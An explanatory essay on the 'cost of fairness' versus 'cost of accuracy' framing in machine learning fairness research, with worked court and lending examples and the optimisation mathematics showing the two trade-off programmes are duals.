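# The "cost of fairness" and the "cost of accuracy" in machine learning, and which side has to justify its sacrifices

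## The claim and the terms it uses

Banks, courts and employers use prediction algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, who stays in jail before trial and who gets a job interview. Researchers who study algorithmic fairness examine whether these predictions treat some people worse than they should, most often by comparing racial groups, or men and women. They often find that making an algorithm fairer also makes its predictions less accurate, and they call the lost accuracy the "cost of fairness".

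Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, point out that if choosing the fairer algorithm means giving up some accuracy, then choosing the more accurate one means giving up some fairness. It would be just as reasonable to call that loss the "cost of accuracy", but "with few exceptions", they write, researchers do not. In their view, this habit "shifts the burden of defensibility to fairness", so that anyone who wants the fairer algorithm has to explain why it is worth the lost accuracy, while nobody asks those who want the most accurate one to justify the lost fairness.

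The argument takes up only a few sentences of their paper, with little evidence to support it. They cite four papers that speak of the cost of fairness but do not count how often either phrase occurs, and they suggest only that the habit "perhaps" comes from a general tendency in machine learning to put accuracy first. One of the four, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017), is also the only exception they cite. Its title uses the usual phrase, but its introduction describes the trade-off in both directions: meeting a fairness criterion can reduce public safety, and pursuing public safety alone can produce "stark racial disparities", as Corbett-Davies and colleagues found in data from Broward County, Florida.

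Cooper had made part of the argument a year earlier in a short workshop paper, *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (Cooper, 2020). Cooper complained that researchers on this trade-off often assume, without saying so, that accuracy "does not have a normative dimension", which would make accuracy purely technical and leave only fairness involving a judgement about right and wrong. Cooper also noticed that researchers describe fairness as coming at a "cost", but did not yet say that this wording requires fairness to be justified. The "burden" in the 2020 paper is instead the one that falls on disadvantaged groups when researchers propose to repair unfair predictions by collecting more data about them.

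### How a classifier works and what accuracy measures

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "will reoffend" and "will not reoffend". To build one, a researcher gathers records of past cases. Each record contains facts about a person (age, earlier arrests, the current charge) and a label, which is the recorded outcome. A training procedure then adjusts a formula until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Often the formula first gives a risk score. A score of 0.8 means about 80 in 100 people with similar records reoffended. The researcher then sets a threshold and counts everyone above it as high risk.

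The researcher keeps some records out of training and uses them to test the classifier. Accuracy is the share of test records for which the classifier's prediction matches the label. If 800 of 1,000 predictions match, the accuracy is 80 percent.

Accuracy is a simple measure that leaves things out. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a standard textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), gives the example of a classifier that predicts that no one will die in traffic next year. It would be right nearly every time but useless. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, whether it keeps a harmless person in jail or releases a dangerous one. The textbook shows that minimising the number of mistakes means setting the threshold at a risk of one half, and that the best threshold changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A decision to maximise plain accuracy therefore already contains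 a judgement about how much each kind of mistake matters, which supports Cooper's complaint of 2020.

Accuracy also depends on the labels. Cooper and Abrams imagine someone who labels photographs of cats and dogs and mistakes Pomeranians for cats. A classifier that learns the same mistake then scores well on the test. Records about people can contain similar errors, which researchers call label bias when they are larger for some groups than for others.

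### Two fairness criteria

Fairness has dozens of mathematical definitions, but two are enough to follow most of the dispute. Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain both with examples from bail decisions. Statistical parity means that each group receives a decision at the same rate, so a court would detain the same share of black defendants as of white defendants. Equal false positive rates means that people who would not do the predicted thing are wrongly flagged at the same rate in each group. A court would meet this definition if, among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime if released, it detained the same share of each group.

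A hypothetical court with 100 defendants from each of two groups, A and B, illustrates the difference. Its classifier puts each defendant in either a higher-risk class, in which 80 percent would reoffend, or a lower-risk class, in which 20 percent would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 50 people: 40 would reoffend, 10 would not | 25 people: 20 would reoffend, 5 would not |
| Lower risk | 50 people: 10 would reoffend, 40 would not | 75 people: 15 would reoffend, 60 would not |

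Suppose the court detains everyone in the higher-risk class and releases everyone else. It is right about 160 of the 200 people, an accuracy of 80 percent, and no other rule based on these two classes does better. But it detains 50 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B, which violates statistical parity. The false positive rates also differ. The court detains 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend (20 percent) and 5 of the 65 in group B (about 8 percent).

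Suppose the court now wants statistical parity. It can release 25 of the higher-risk people in group A, so that it detains 25 percent of each group. Of those released, 20 will reoffend and 5 will not, so the court makes 20 new mistakes and corrects 5 old ones, and its accuracy falls from 80 to 72.5 percent. It could also reach parity by detaining 25 lower-risk people from group B. The loss of accuracy would be the same, but different people would suffer from it. If the court chooses the releases, the false positive rates are 10 percent in group A and about 8 percent in group B, which is closer than before but still unequal. A rule that meets one fairness criterion may therefore fail another.

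Disagreement about which fairness criterion to use drove much of the field's early work. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants for their risk of reoffending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. By another measure the tool treated the groups equally, since black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can satisfy both measures of fairness except in highly unusual circumstances. Cooper and Abrams's claim about cost concerns a different conflict, between fairness and accuracy.

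### The trade-off curve

Cooper and Abrams explain the curve with a company that has a fixed amount of steel and can make cars or planes from it. On a graph with cars on one axis and planes on the other, a curve joins all the combinations that use the steel without waste. The company lacks the steel to reach any point above the curve. At any point below it, the company could make more cars or more planes from the same steel. Along the curve, making more of one means making fewer of the other. A manager can count the cars given up for each extra plane or the planes given up for each extra car.

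The trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness, also called the Pareto frontier, consists of the decision rules that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in the other. In the invented court, the rule with 80 percent accuracy and a gap of 25 percentage points between the detention rates lies at one end, and the rule with 72.5 percent accuracy and no gap lies at the other. The court can also choose a rule between these two. For example, if it releases 10 of the higher-risk people in group A, its accuracy is 77 percent and the gap is 15 points.

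Two people comparing the same pair of rules can report different losses, depending on which rule they start from. Someone who starts from the most accurate rule will say that fairness costs 7.5 points of accuracy, while someone who starts from the rule with equal detention rates will say that accuracy costs a gap of 25 points. The starting rule is the baseline, and in most of this research it is the most accurate rule. This follows easily from how researchers set up the problem. They name an objective, which is the quantity to maximise, and a constraint, which every permitted solution must meet. Corbett-Davies and colleagues maximise public safety subject to fairness constraints, and *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, reports that research on fair machine learning still often maximises accuracy under a fairness constraint.

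Economists who study the curve tend to treat the choice of a point as a matter of preference. *Algorithm Design* (2021) measures accuracy by the error rate in each of two groups and fairness by the difference between those rates, and describes three kinds of designer. A utilitarian wants the fewest errors overall, a Rawlsian (after the philosopher John Rawls) wants to reduce errors in the group with the higher error rate, and an egalitarian wants the smallest gap between the rates. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025), a planner picks a point by weighting each group's error. If one group makes up 90 percent of the population, giving its error a weight of 0.9 counts every person equally, while a weight of 0.5 counts the two groups equally.

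The cost of fairness is the accuracy, or other benefit, that a decision-maker gives up to meet a fairness criterion. The cost of accuracy is the fairness that a decision-maker gives up by choosing a rule for accuracy alone. Barocas and colleagues use "The cost of fairness" differently, as the title of a section on who should pay for undoing past disadvantage, for instance whether a university or taxpayers should fund summer classes for students from poorer schools.

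Cooper and Abrams also doubt that the trade-off curve is the right picture. They argue that fairness and accuracy may often go together, and that a researcher who starts by assuming a trade-off has ruled that out. This objection is different from the one about the burden of justification and slightly in tension with it, because neither side has a sacrifice to defend where the fairer rule is also the more accurate one.

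### The burden of justification

Whoever has the burden of justification must give a good reason for their choice, or the other option stands. Suppose a committee has always met on Tuesdays and one member would prefer Thursdays. The burden is on that member, because the committee will keep meeting on Tuesdays unless the member gives a good reason to change, even though nobody has ever given a reason for Tuesdays.

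Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, start the modern discussion of this idea with Archbishop Whately, author of a nineteenth-century rhetoric textbook. Whately called the favoured position a presumption, meaning that the claim "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it". He stressed that this does not make the claim more probable. In one of his examples, whoever possesses a piece of property keeps it until someone else shows a better right. The side with the burden must produce reasons and must give way if they are too weak, which Godden and Walton call a considerable disadvantage.

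The disadvantage is greatest where the reasons on both sides are hard to weigh, because then the default stays in place. The invented court, for example, has to compare 7.5 points of accuracy with a gap of 25 points in detention rates, and the two have no common unit. An undecided judge keeps whichever rule is the default, whether that is the accurate rule or equal detention.

The burden of proof can also shift without any new facts. Whately imagines someone who wants to abolish a restriction and is told that every change needs a reason. The reformer can reply that every restriction is itself an evil, so its defenders must show why it is necessary.

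### Four claims in one

What Cooper and Abrams say in a few sentences contains four separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Researchers write about the cost of fairness and seldom about the cost of accuracy. This is a claim about published papers, and reading them and counting the phrases can test it.
2. The one-sided wording has no basis in the mathematics. Here the test is a proof: whether the two costs are really interchangeable on a trade-off curve, and whether they remain so when a researcher makes accuracy the objective and fairness the constraint.
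3. The wording changes what people demand reasons for. This is a claim about psychology and about institutions. Experiments can test it by describing the same trade-off to different people in different words. Legal and organisational rules are relevant as well, since they often state outright who has to give reasons, whatever phrase researchers prefer.
4. The burden that results is in the wrong place. Only an argument about values can settle this, though measurements help, because the case for treating the accurate rule as the default is weaker if its accuracy is partly an effect of bad labels.

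A reader may agree that researchers talk only about the cost of fairness, and that they could as well talk about the cost of accuracy, and still think the phrase harmless. The logician Alfred Sidgwick, whom Godden and Walton also discuss, gave a reason to take this view seriously when he objected to Whately in 1884 that a burden of proof has force only where some authority enforces it, as a judge does in court. In ordinary argument nobody has to accept the burden that an opponent assigns, and the only penalty for misplacing it is that an assertion goes untested. Academic papers have reviewers and readers but no judge, so the claim that a phrase assigns a burden there needs evidence. Cooper and Abrams write that the usual wording "implies" that the costs of fairness need justification, but they do not show that anyone draws that implication.

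A reader may also agree that the wording puts the burden of justification on those who favour fairness, and think the burden belongs there. Cooper and Abrams themselves report that some computer scientists put accuracy first in medicine, because a fairer but less accurate test could miss more cancers. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that the rule that maximises public safety applies one risk threshold to every defendant, and that this also satisfies an important idea of equality. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply that people who speak of a loss of accuracy mistake the model's own prediction for the best possible baseline. They call it "convenient for those who want to resist fairness limitations" to describe fairness as a benefit to some that burdens others.

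## How research papers use the word "cost"

The idea that equality has a cost is much older than fair machine learning. The American economist Arthur Okun popularized it in his 1975 book *Equality and Efficiency: The Big Tradeoff*. Okun compared taxing the rich to help the poor with carrying money in a leaky bucket. Some of the money is lost, for instance because administration is expensive and people may work less, and Okun asked readers how big a leak they would accept. In this comparison, the unequal distribution is the starting point and the leak is the cost of equality. But Okun also described the trade-off in the other direction, writing that the pursuit of efficiency creates inequality.

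### The "price of fairness" in operations research

Operations researchers, who study how to allocate scarce resources such as hospital beds and landing slots, later quantified the idea. In 2011 Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis published *The Price of Fairness*, which measured the share of the total benefit that a manager loses by dividing a resource fairly instead of maximizing the total. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) credits them with the concept. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019) credits a 2012 paper by Caragiannis and colleagues instead, so two groups seem to have arrived at the phrase at about the same time.

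The phrase "price of fairness" follows a naming pattern from game theory. The "price of anarchy" is what a group can lose when all its members act selfishly instead of following the best plan for the group, and the "price of stability" is a milder version of the same measure. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* compares its own two measures to this pair, since one measures the loss under the best fair division and the other the loss under the worst. Hardly anyone would read "price of stability" as a demand to justify stability. The pattern may therefore explain why researchers write "price of fairness" even if they don't mean to demand that fairness be justified.

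A year later, in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) also defined a "price of efficiency". They measured fairness by the benefit that the worst-off party receives, and the price of efficiency is the share of that benefit the party loses when the manager cares more about the total. They calculated how large the price of fairness and the price of efficiency can each get in the worst case and plotted the two on one graph.

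They also suggested how a manager might use the graph. Suppose four parties share a resource, and the manager can choose a rule on a scale where 0 gives inequality no weight and higher numbers give it more. A manager who wants to be as fair as possible, but will give up at most 20 percent of the total, would choose about 1. A manager who wants to be as efficient as possible, but will let the worst-off party lose at most 20 percent, would choose about 3. Both managers accept a 20 percent loss, but the second, who measures it from the fairest rule, picks a clearly fairer one. So it matters which of the two costs people talk about, at least if they go on to set a limit on it.

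The case study in the same paper is about a fair rule that was already in force. When bad weather reduces the capacity of American airports, the Federal Aviation Administration allocates the remaining landing and take-off slots in the order of the original schedule, a method regarded as fair. Researchers had proposed plans that could cut total delay by close to 10 percent, but by 2012 the agency had adopted none of them. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, one of the main reasons was that the plans did not address whether the airlines would share the gains equitably. When they tested this on flight data from two days of bad weather, the plan with the least total delay gave some airlines large savings and others none. Here the fair rule was the default and the efficient plan needed justification, even though the paper uses the term "price of fairness."

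The reverse phrase is still in use. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) defines both the price of fairness and the price of efficiency and uses them to compare ways of sharing energy. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* uses the more familiar framing. It introduces its subject by saying that a fair solution will "naturally" reduce efficiency, but a few paragraphs later it grants that in many applications looking at efficiency alone would be inappropriate.

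### The phrase moves into machine learning

Machine learning papers had "the cost of fairness" in their titles by 2017. Menon and Williamson used the phrase that year in *The cost of fairness in classification*, a mathematical study of how much accuracy a classifier must lose to meet a fairness requirement. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also used it in a 2017 title, but they headed one section of their paper "The cost of public safety".

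Menon and Williamson's first example is an employer who wants software to find suitable job candidates. The employer may have to stop the classifier from discriminating by race, and subject to that, they write, "we would of course like our classifier to be as accurate as possible". The "of course" implies that the wish for accuracy needs no explanation. They also use "performance" to mean predicting well, and they call the loss that fairness brings a "degradation in performance". They call prediction without any fairness requirement "our original problem". This usage closely fits Cooper and Abrams's description.

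But one can also read the same passage as treating fairness as fixed and accepting whatever accuracy that allows. The employer in the example is "required" to limit discrimination, and nothing suggests that the employer may drop the requirement if accuracy suffers too much. Similarly, a builder who has to follow the fire code may still want to know what the fire doors cost, without questioning the code.

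*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) is better evidence for Cooper and Abrams. It borrows the older phrase to define a "price of fairness constraints", the rise in prediction errors compared with the best classifier without them. It then suggests that researchers could use this price to choose their constraints, so that the loss in accuracy "is not too much". A designer who followed this advice would start with a tolerable loss of accuracy and accept whatever degree of fairness fits within it. However, the paper also proves that the price is zero under some conditions, so its use of the phrase does not imply that fairness always reduces accuracy.

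People who think the cost is small also use the phrase. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) argues that earlier work, including Menon and Williamson's, overestimates the cost of fairness for organisations that can select only a small share of people, or that select nearly everyone. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object to the way people count the cost, but they use the words "Cost of AI Fairness" in their title because they could hardly argue against the idea without naming it. The phrase is therefore a poor guide to what a paper's authors believe. It is a worse guide to what readers will conclude, since they may well come away from these two papers thinking that the cost of fairness is small.

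### The "typical model" of 2025

*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, December 2025) illustrates that the habit has lasted. The framework is meant to let people with different values negotiate over a model, and they can decide how much weight to give each of its eight measures of fairness. Training then minimises the model's prediction errors minus λ (lambda) times its overall fairness score, where λ is a number that sets how heavily fairness counts.

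The formula treats accuracy and fairness as two goals, and Rahman and colleagues describe them that way, but their account of the results is more one-sided. They call the model with λ set to zero, which ignores fairness, the "typical model" and use it as the baseline for every comparison. They then describe gains in fairness as coming with "accuracy costs" or "at the expense of" accuracy. The word "typical" is probably accurate, since they also report that few organisations have adopted methods for reducing bias. But it makes a common practice look like the natural starting point and every other model look like a departure from it.

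Papers may start from the accurate end partly because it is easier. Menon and Williamson point out that a classifier that decides completely at random is as fair as possible by their measure, because it treats all groups alike, but it would be a poor baseline for counting losses. A better starting point on the fair side would be the most accurate rule that satisfies the fairness criterion, like the rule with equal detention rates in the invented court. Finding that rule takes more work than setting λ to zero.

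Their results for the COMPAS data are easy to turn round. Rahman and colleagues measure fairness by ratios that equal 1 when the groups fare the same. The typical model is about 96.6 percent accurate, and on the measures that compare predictions across groups it scores between roughly 0.55 and 0.64. A model that they tune to the likely wishes of civil rights organisations scores 0.95 and is 96.1 percent accurate. One can say that fairness costs about half a percentage point of accuracy. One can also say that the typical model gives up at least 0.3 on the fairness ratio to gain that half point, and put this way it is the typical model that seems to need a defence. (Studies of these data more often report accuracies of 65 to 70 percent, so the example is better evidence of how the authors count than of what fairness costs in a real court.)

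In this case study they even swap the usual objective and constraint. For each interested party, they look for the model that is fairest by that party's chosen measure, provided that its accuracy stays within five percentage points of the model with no fairness term. The baseline is unchanged and the limit still protects accuracy, so a researcher can make fairness the objective and still treat the most accurate model as the default.

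Rahman and colleagues also list, among the reasons organisations hold back, a fear that too much attention to fairness will damage accuracy. If that is right, organisations do expect fairness to be justified. However, the source they cite for it is a technical paper on a fairness criterion, which is weaker evidence of organisations' motives than asking them would be.

### A second cost of fairness

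In *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (September 2026) study organisations such as call centres and hospitals, which choose between policies for staffing or for deciding whom to serve first. They call the familiar loss of overall performance the "operational cost" of fairness. They add an "implementation cost", which is the amount of data an organisation needs before it can be confident that it has found the best of the fair policies.

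This second cost can be large even when the first is small. Suppose a hospital wants two groups of patients to have comparable waiting times. It could compare the groups' average waits or their very longest waits, and both comparisons may lead it to the same policy, with the same loss of performance. But very long waits are rare, so the hospital has to observe many more patients to compare them reliably. It also needs far more data when a policy only just meets the criterion. If the hospital lowers the largest gap it permits so that the policy passes by half the margin, it needs about four times as much data.

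The term "cost of fairness" is less neutral than the quantity it describes. Liu and colleagues state clearly that the implementation cost of fairness is the total amount of data needed, including the data for ranking the policies by overall performance, which a manager with no interest in fairness would also need. The paper defines the extra amount that fairness adds as a separate quantity, but it uses the name "cost of fairness" for the total. A reader who sees only the total will blame fairness for some expenses that the organisation would have had anyway.

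According to the paper, a manager whose data fall short can collect more, allow a larger gap between the groups, or switch to another suitable measure of fairness. The first option makes the organisation pay for more evidence, while the second relaxes the fairness requirement. The approach also assumes that a policy must be shown to be fair before anyone adopts it, so the burden of proof falls on the policy, even if the name of the cost suggests otherwise.

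### From phrases to values

Close reading can show that a usage exists and has lasted, but not how common it is. Cooper and Abrams give no count, and a search for "cost" would also pick up unrelated uses. In Menon and Williamson's paper, the word appears mostly in the technical term "cost-sensitive", which describes measures that treat one kind of mistake as worse than another. A search for a full phrase such as "cost of fairness" would miss authors who write about a "price", a "degradation" or an "expense" and mean the same loss.

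The nearest thing to a measurement of how papers use the word "cost" is a study of the values they express, not their phrases. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose famous papers because these both reflect and shape what the field admires. Six researchers divided up the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the values each one expressed, meaning the properties the paper presents as desirable. They also graded how well each paper connected its project to a need of society. Two people read 40 percent of the papers independently, and they agreed substantially on the grades but only moderately on which values a paper expressed.

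Performance, which includes accuracy, appeared as a value in 96 of the 100 papers. Generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) appeared in 89 and efficiency in 84. None of the papers mentioned justice. Sixty-eight mentioned no societal need, and another 17 named one without explaining how the project would serve it. The other 15 gave some explanation, but Birhane and colleagues considered only four of those rigorous. At least 81 of the 100 papers must therefore have praised performance without explaining how the project would help society.

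They also found that authors wrote "progress" or "improvement" when they meant higher accuracy. These authors measured performance by giving every prediction equal weight in an average, which can hide poor results for small groups, and none of the 100 papers discussed an alternative. This supports Cooper and Abrams's guess that the one-sided talk of cost comes from a wider tendency in machine learning to put accuracy first.

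However, Birhane and colleagues graded whether a paper gave a social reason for its project, not whether it gave a reason for preferring accuracy to fairness. Most of the papers did give reasons, usually that other researchers needed a faster method or a better understanding of an old one. That may be all we can reasonably expect from a paper on the theory of neural networks. The sample also consists of famous papers from machine learning in general, and it ends in 2019, a year before NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Papers on fairness are likely to open with a social problem and might have been graded much higher.

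In a much larger study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. They labelled about a thousand sentences by hand and used lists of typical words to find the same values in the rest. Performance was again among the values that computer vision papers emphasised. In the subfields related to AI, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade, so authors there were saying more about what they considered good in their work.

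Birhane and colleagues also tried automatic labelling, but rejected it because it favoured values that are easy to spot and missed subtler ones. Jiang and colleagues got reasonably good results from their word lists, but they combined fairness, privacy and ethics in a single category. They also recorded only whether an abstract expresses a value, so their data don't show whether the paper goes on to defend it.

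*Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) argues that machine learning researchers still treat a good score on a standard dataset as enough evidence that a system will be useful, even in the parts of the big conferences that specialise in applications. It contrasts this with IAAI, a conference on applied AI, where papers usually offer more varied evidence for their claims about society. It also argues that purely theoretical papers can make such claims implicitly, and that researchers should state them openly and defend them.

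## What the mathematics of a trade-off curve says

Whether researchers could just as well speak of a cost of accuracy is partly a mathematical question, and one example covers most of the mathematics. A lender has 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. In group A, 60 people have a 90 percent chance of repaying a loan and 40 have a 40 percent chance. In group B, 40 people have a 90 percent chance and 60 have a 40 percent chance. The lender knows each applicant's group and chance of repaying. A decision is correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default.

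The most accurate rule is to approve only the upper band. On average, 90 of the 100 people the lender approves will repay, and 60 of the 100 it refuses would have defaulted. That makes 150 correct decisions out of 200, an expected accuracy of 75 percent. But the lender approves 60 percent of group A and only 40 percent of group B.

To reach statistical parity, the lender can also approve 20 people from B's lower band. Of these 20, 8 will repay and 12 will default, so the lender corrects 8 mistakes and makes 12 new ones, and accuracy falls to 73 percent. (Refusing 20 people from A's upper band would also equalise the rates, but accuracy would fall to 67 percent.)

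| The lender approves | Approval rate in A | Approval rate in B | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the upper band only | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 75% |
| also 10 from B's lower band | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 74% |
| also 20 from B's lower band | 60% | 60% | none | 73% |
| everyone | 100% | 100% | none | 65% |

### Maximising accuracy under a limit on unfairness

Optimisers call a problem with an objective and constraints a programme. The usual programme in fair machine learning is:

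maximise accuracy, among all rules whose gap is at most δ

Here δ (delta) is the largest gap the designer allows. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses this programme to estimate the lowest error any classifier could reach at each level of unfairness, so that developers can see how much higher their own models' error is.

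The best rule approves applicants whose chance of repaying is at least their group's threshold. With no limit on the gap in approval rates, both thresholds are ½. To narrow the gap, the lender raises the threshold for the favoured group and lowers it for the other. Each threshold shifts by λ/(2π), where λ measures how strongly the limit constrains the lender and π is the group's share of the population. Each group in the example is half the population, so the thresholds are ½ + λ for group A and ½ − λ for group B.

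When λ reaches 0.1, B's threshold has come down to 40 percent and its lower band starts to qualify. A's threshold has gone up to 60 percent, which changes nothing, because nobody in A has a chance between 40 and 90 percent. The number 0.1 is also an exchange rate: closing the gap by one point costs 0.1 points of accuracy, and closing all 20 costs 2 points. (The formula doesn't settle which 20 of the 60 people in B's lower band get a loan, since they are all alike to the lender. Sharma and colleagues assume that chances vary continuously, which rules out such ties.)

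The price of fairness is the best value without the constraint minus the best value with it, so here it is 75 − 73 = 2 points. The share that Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis measured in *The Price of Fairness* is this difference divided by the best value:

price of fairness = (SYSTEM − FAIR) / SYSTEM

SYSTEM is the largest total benefit possible, and FAIR is the total benefit under the fair rule. If we measure benefit by accuracy, the lender's price of fairness is 2/75, or about 2.7 percent.

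Some papers report the largest value this share can take in any case the model allows. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026), for example, proves that in its model the share can come close to 100 percent even when the two groups are almost identical. Designers can take such a result as a warning about what could happen, but it gives little indication of what a typical lender would lose.

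### Why a constraint never helps

In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) explains the trade-off with sets. Take all the models that a training procedure could produce, and then only those that meet some constraint. The best model in the smaller set can at most equal the best model in the larger one, just as the tallest pupil in a class can't be taller than the tallest in the school. In symbols, where H is the set of all models, H<sub>C</sub> is the part that meets the constraint and loss is the measure of error:

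lowest loss in H<sub>C</sub> ≥ lowest loss in H

Adding a fairness constraint never raises the best measured performance, because it only narrows the choice of models. It need not lower it either, since the best model may already meet the constraint. Fazelpour also defines a set of accurate models, whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best. If one of these models meets the constraint, fairness increases the loss by no more than the tolerance. For a lender with a tolerance of 2 points, the rule with equal approval rates is accurate enough and meets the constraint. With a tolerance of 1 point, no rule does both. Fazelpour points out that accurate models often differ widely in other respects, so it would be a mistake to assume in advance that fairness must reduce accuracy.

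The inequality holds for any constraint on the model, not only fairness. Fazelpour applies the same reasoning to the demand that people be able to understand a model, and it would also apply to a limit of ten variables. It applies to accuracy too. If the lender considers only rules that are at least 75 percent accurate, the smallest gap it can find is no smaller than the smallest gap among all rules. Anyone who cites the theorem to show that a demand for fairness can only hurt accuracy must also accept that a demand for accuracy can only hurt fairness.

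It also holds only for the quantity the designer optimises, on the records the designer has. A constrained model may still do better on new cases. Fazelpour argues that giving up some accuracy in a model can make the decisions people reach with it both more accurate and fairer.

### Maximising fairness under a floor on accuracy

The reverse programme swaps the objective and the constraint:

minimise the gap, among all rules whose accuracy is at least *a*

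Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, set out both programmes side by side. They don't work with the gap in approval rates directly, because it makes training hard. Instead they use a covariance, which measures how strongly membership of a group goes together with being on the favourable side of the classifier's dividing line. In their experiments a lower covariance went with more equal rates, though they have no exact formula that links the two. Their reverse programme makes this covariance as small as possible on the condition that

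loss ≤ (1 + γ) × loss of the most accurate model

where γ (gamma) is the extra loss that the designer will put up with. If γ is zero, the programme looks for the fairest model that is still as good as the best one, by the measure of loss used in training.

Zafar and colleagues wanted the reverse programme to accommodate business needs. US discrimination law lets an employer justify some disparity that the work requires, and they read this as requiring the least disparity compatible with the employer's performance targets. The journal version of *Fairness Constraints* (2019) calls the programme a "dual formulation". Their accuracy floor is still a percentage of what the most accurate model achieves, so that model remains the baseline even in the reverse programme, as it did in the COMPAS case study by Rahman and colleagues.

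The two programmes lead the lender to the same rules. If it allows a gap of at most 10 points, the best it can do is approve 10 people from B's lower band, for an accuracy of 74 percent. If it demands an accuracy of at least 74 percent, the smallest gap it can reach is 10 points, by approving the same number from the same band. For any gap limit *g* between 0 and 20 points, and any accuracy floor *a* between 73 and 75 percent:

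highest accuracy = 73 + *g*/10

smallest gap = 10 × (*a* − 73)

The two formulas are inverses. The first gives a loss of 0.1 points of accuracy for each point of fairness gained, and the second gives a loss of 10 points of fairness for each point of accuracy gained. These rates are reciprocals, like the price of a euro in dollars and the price of a dollar in euros.

This works wherever each loosening of the limit raises the achievable accuracy. Suppose the most accurate rule allowed under a 10-point limit has a 10-point gap, but some other rule is just as accurate with a gap of only 9 points. Then loosening the limit from 9 points to 10 would not raise the achievable accuracy, which contradicts the assumption. The first rule therefore has the smallest gap at its level of accuracy, so it also solves the reverse programme. *Variational properties of value functions* (2012) proves a general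 theorem of this kind, which doesn't depend on the curve having a convenient shape.

Swapping the goal and the constraint is a very old idea. Someone fencing off land along a straight coast can ask how much land a given length of rope will enclose, or how little rope will enclose a given amount of land. *Level-set methods for convex optimization* (2016) points out that the best shape is a semicircle in both cases. It also mentions the standard theory of investment, in which an investor minimises risk subject to a floor on returns. Investors can just as easily ask how much return they give up for more safety as how much safety they give up for more return.

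### Where the two programmes come apart

As *A perturbation view of level-set methods for convex optimization* (2020) stresses, the correspondence needs a constraint that binds, meaning that the solution sits at the limit. Suppose the lender sets its accuracy floor at 70 percent. It can close the gap with the 73 percent rule. It can also approve half of each group by refusing 10 people from A's upper band and adding 10 from B's lower band, but that rule is only 70 percent accurate. Both rules have a gap of zero, so the reverse programme could return either one. *Solving Inverse Problems for Steady-State Equations using A Multiple Criteria Model* (2019) describes this as a general drawback of turning one goal into a constraint, since the solution may still leave room to improve on one goal without doing worse on another. Stating the cost of accuracy properly therefore takes an extra step,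 which is to choose the most accurate of the fairest rules.

The trade-off ends at a gap of 20 points, and beyond that more unfairness means less accuracy. If the lender had to have a gap of exactly 30 points, it would do best to approve 10 people from A's lower band, and accuracy would drop to 74 percent. Neither cost exists in this region, because narrowing the gap also raises accuracy. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) finds the same shape in its simulations, where the lowest possible loss first falls as the required gap grows and then rises again. The usual graph leaves out the second part because it shows the best rule with a gap of *at most* a given size.

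### What is not symmetrical

So Cooper and Abrams are right that the same curve supports both phrases, but the two descriptions may still differ in some respects.

The exchange rate of 10 points of fairness for one point of accuracy depends on the units. One point of accuracy is 2 decisions out of 200, while one point of the gap is 1 applicant out of the 100 in group B. Zafar and colleagues, for example, use the "80 percent rule", a guideline from US regulators under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the other's. The lender's most accurate rule has a ratio of 40 to 60, or 67 percent, so it falls short. Approving 8 more people in group B would be enough to pass, and accuracy would then be 74.2 percent. As in the invented court, the two losses have no common unit, so the curve alone doesn't show which is larger.

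Compared with the rule that equalises approval rates, the most accurate rule refuses 8 applicants in group B who would have repaid, and it avoids 12 defaults. "Fairness costs 2 points of accuracy" and "the last 2 points of accuracy cost a 20-point gap" both describe this exchange. A reader can't tell from either phrase that all 8 good borrowers belong to group B, or who is hurt by the 12 defaults. Those hurt probably include some of the borrowers themselves, if a default ruins their credit.

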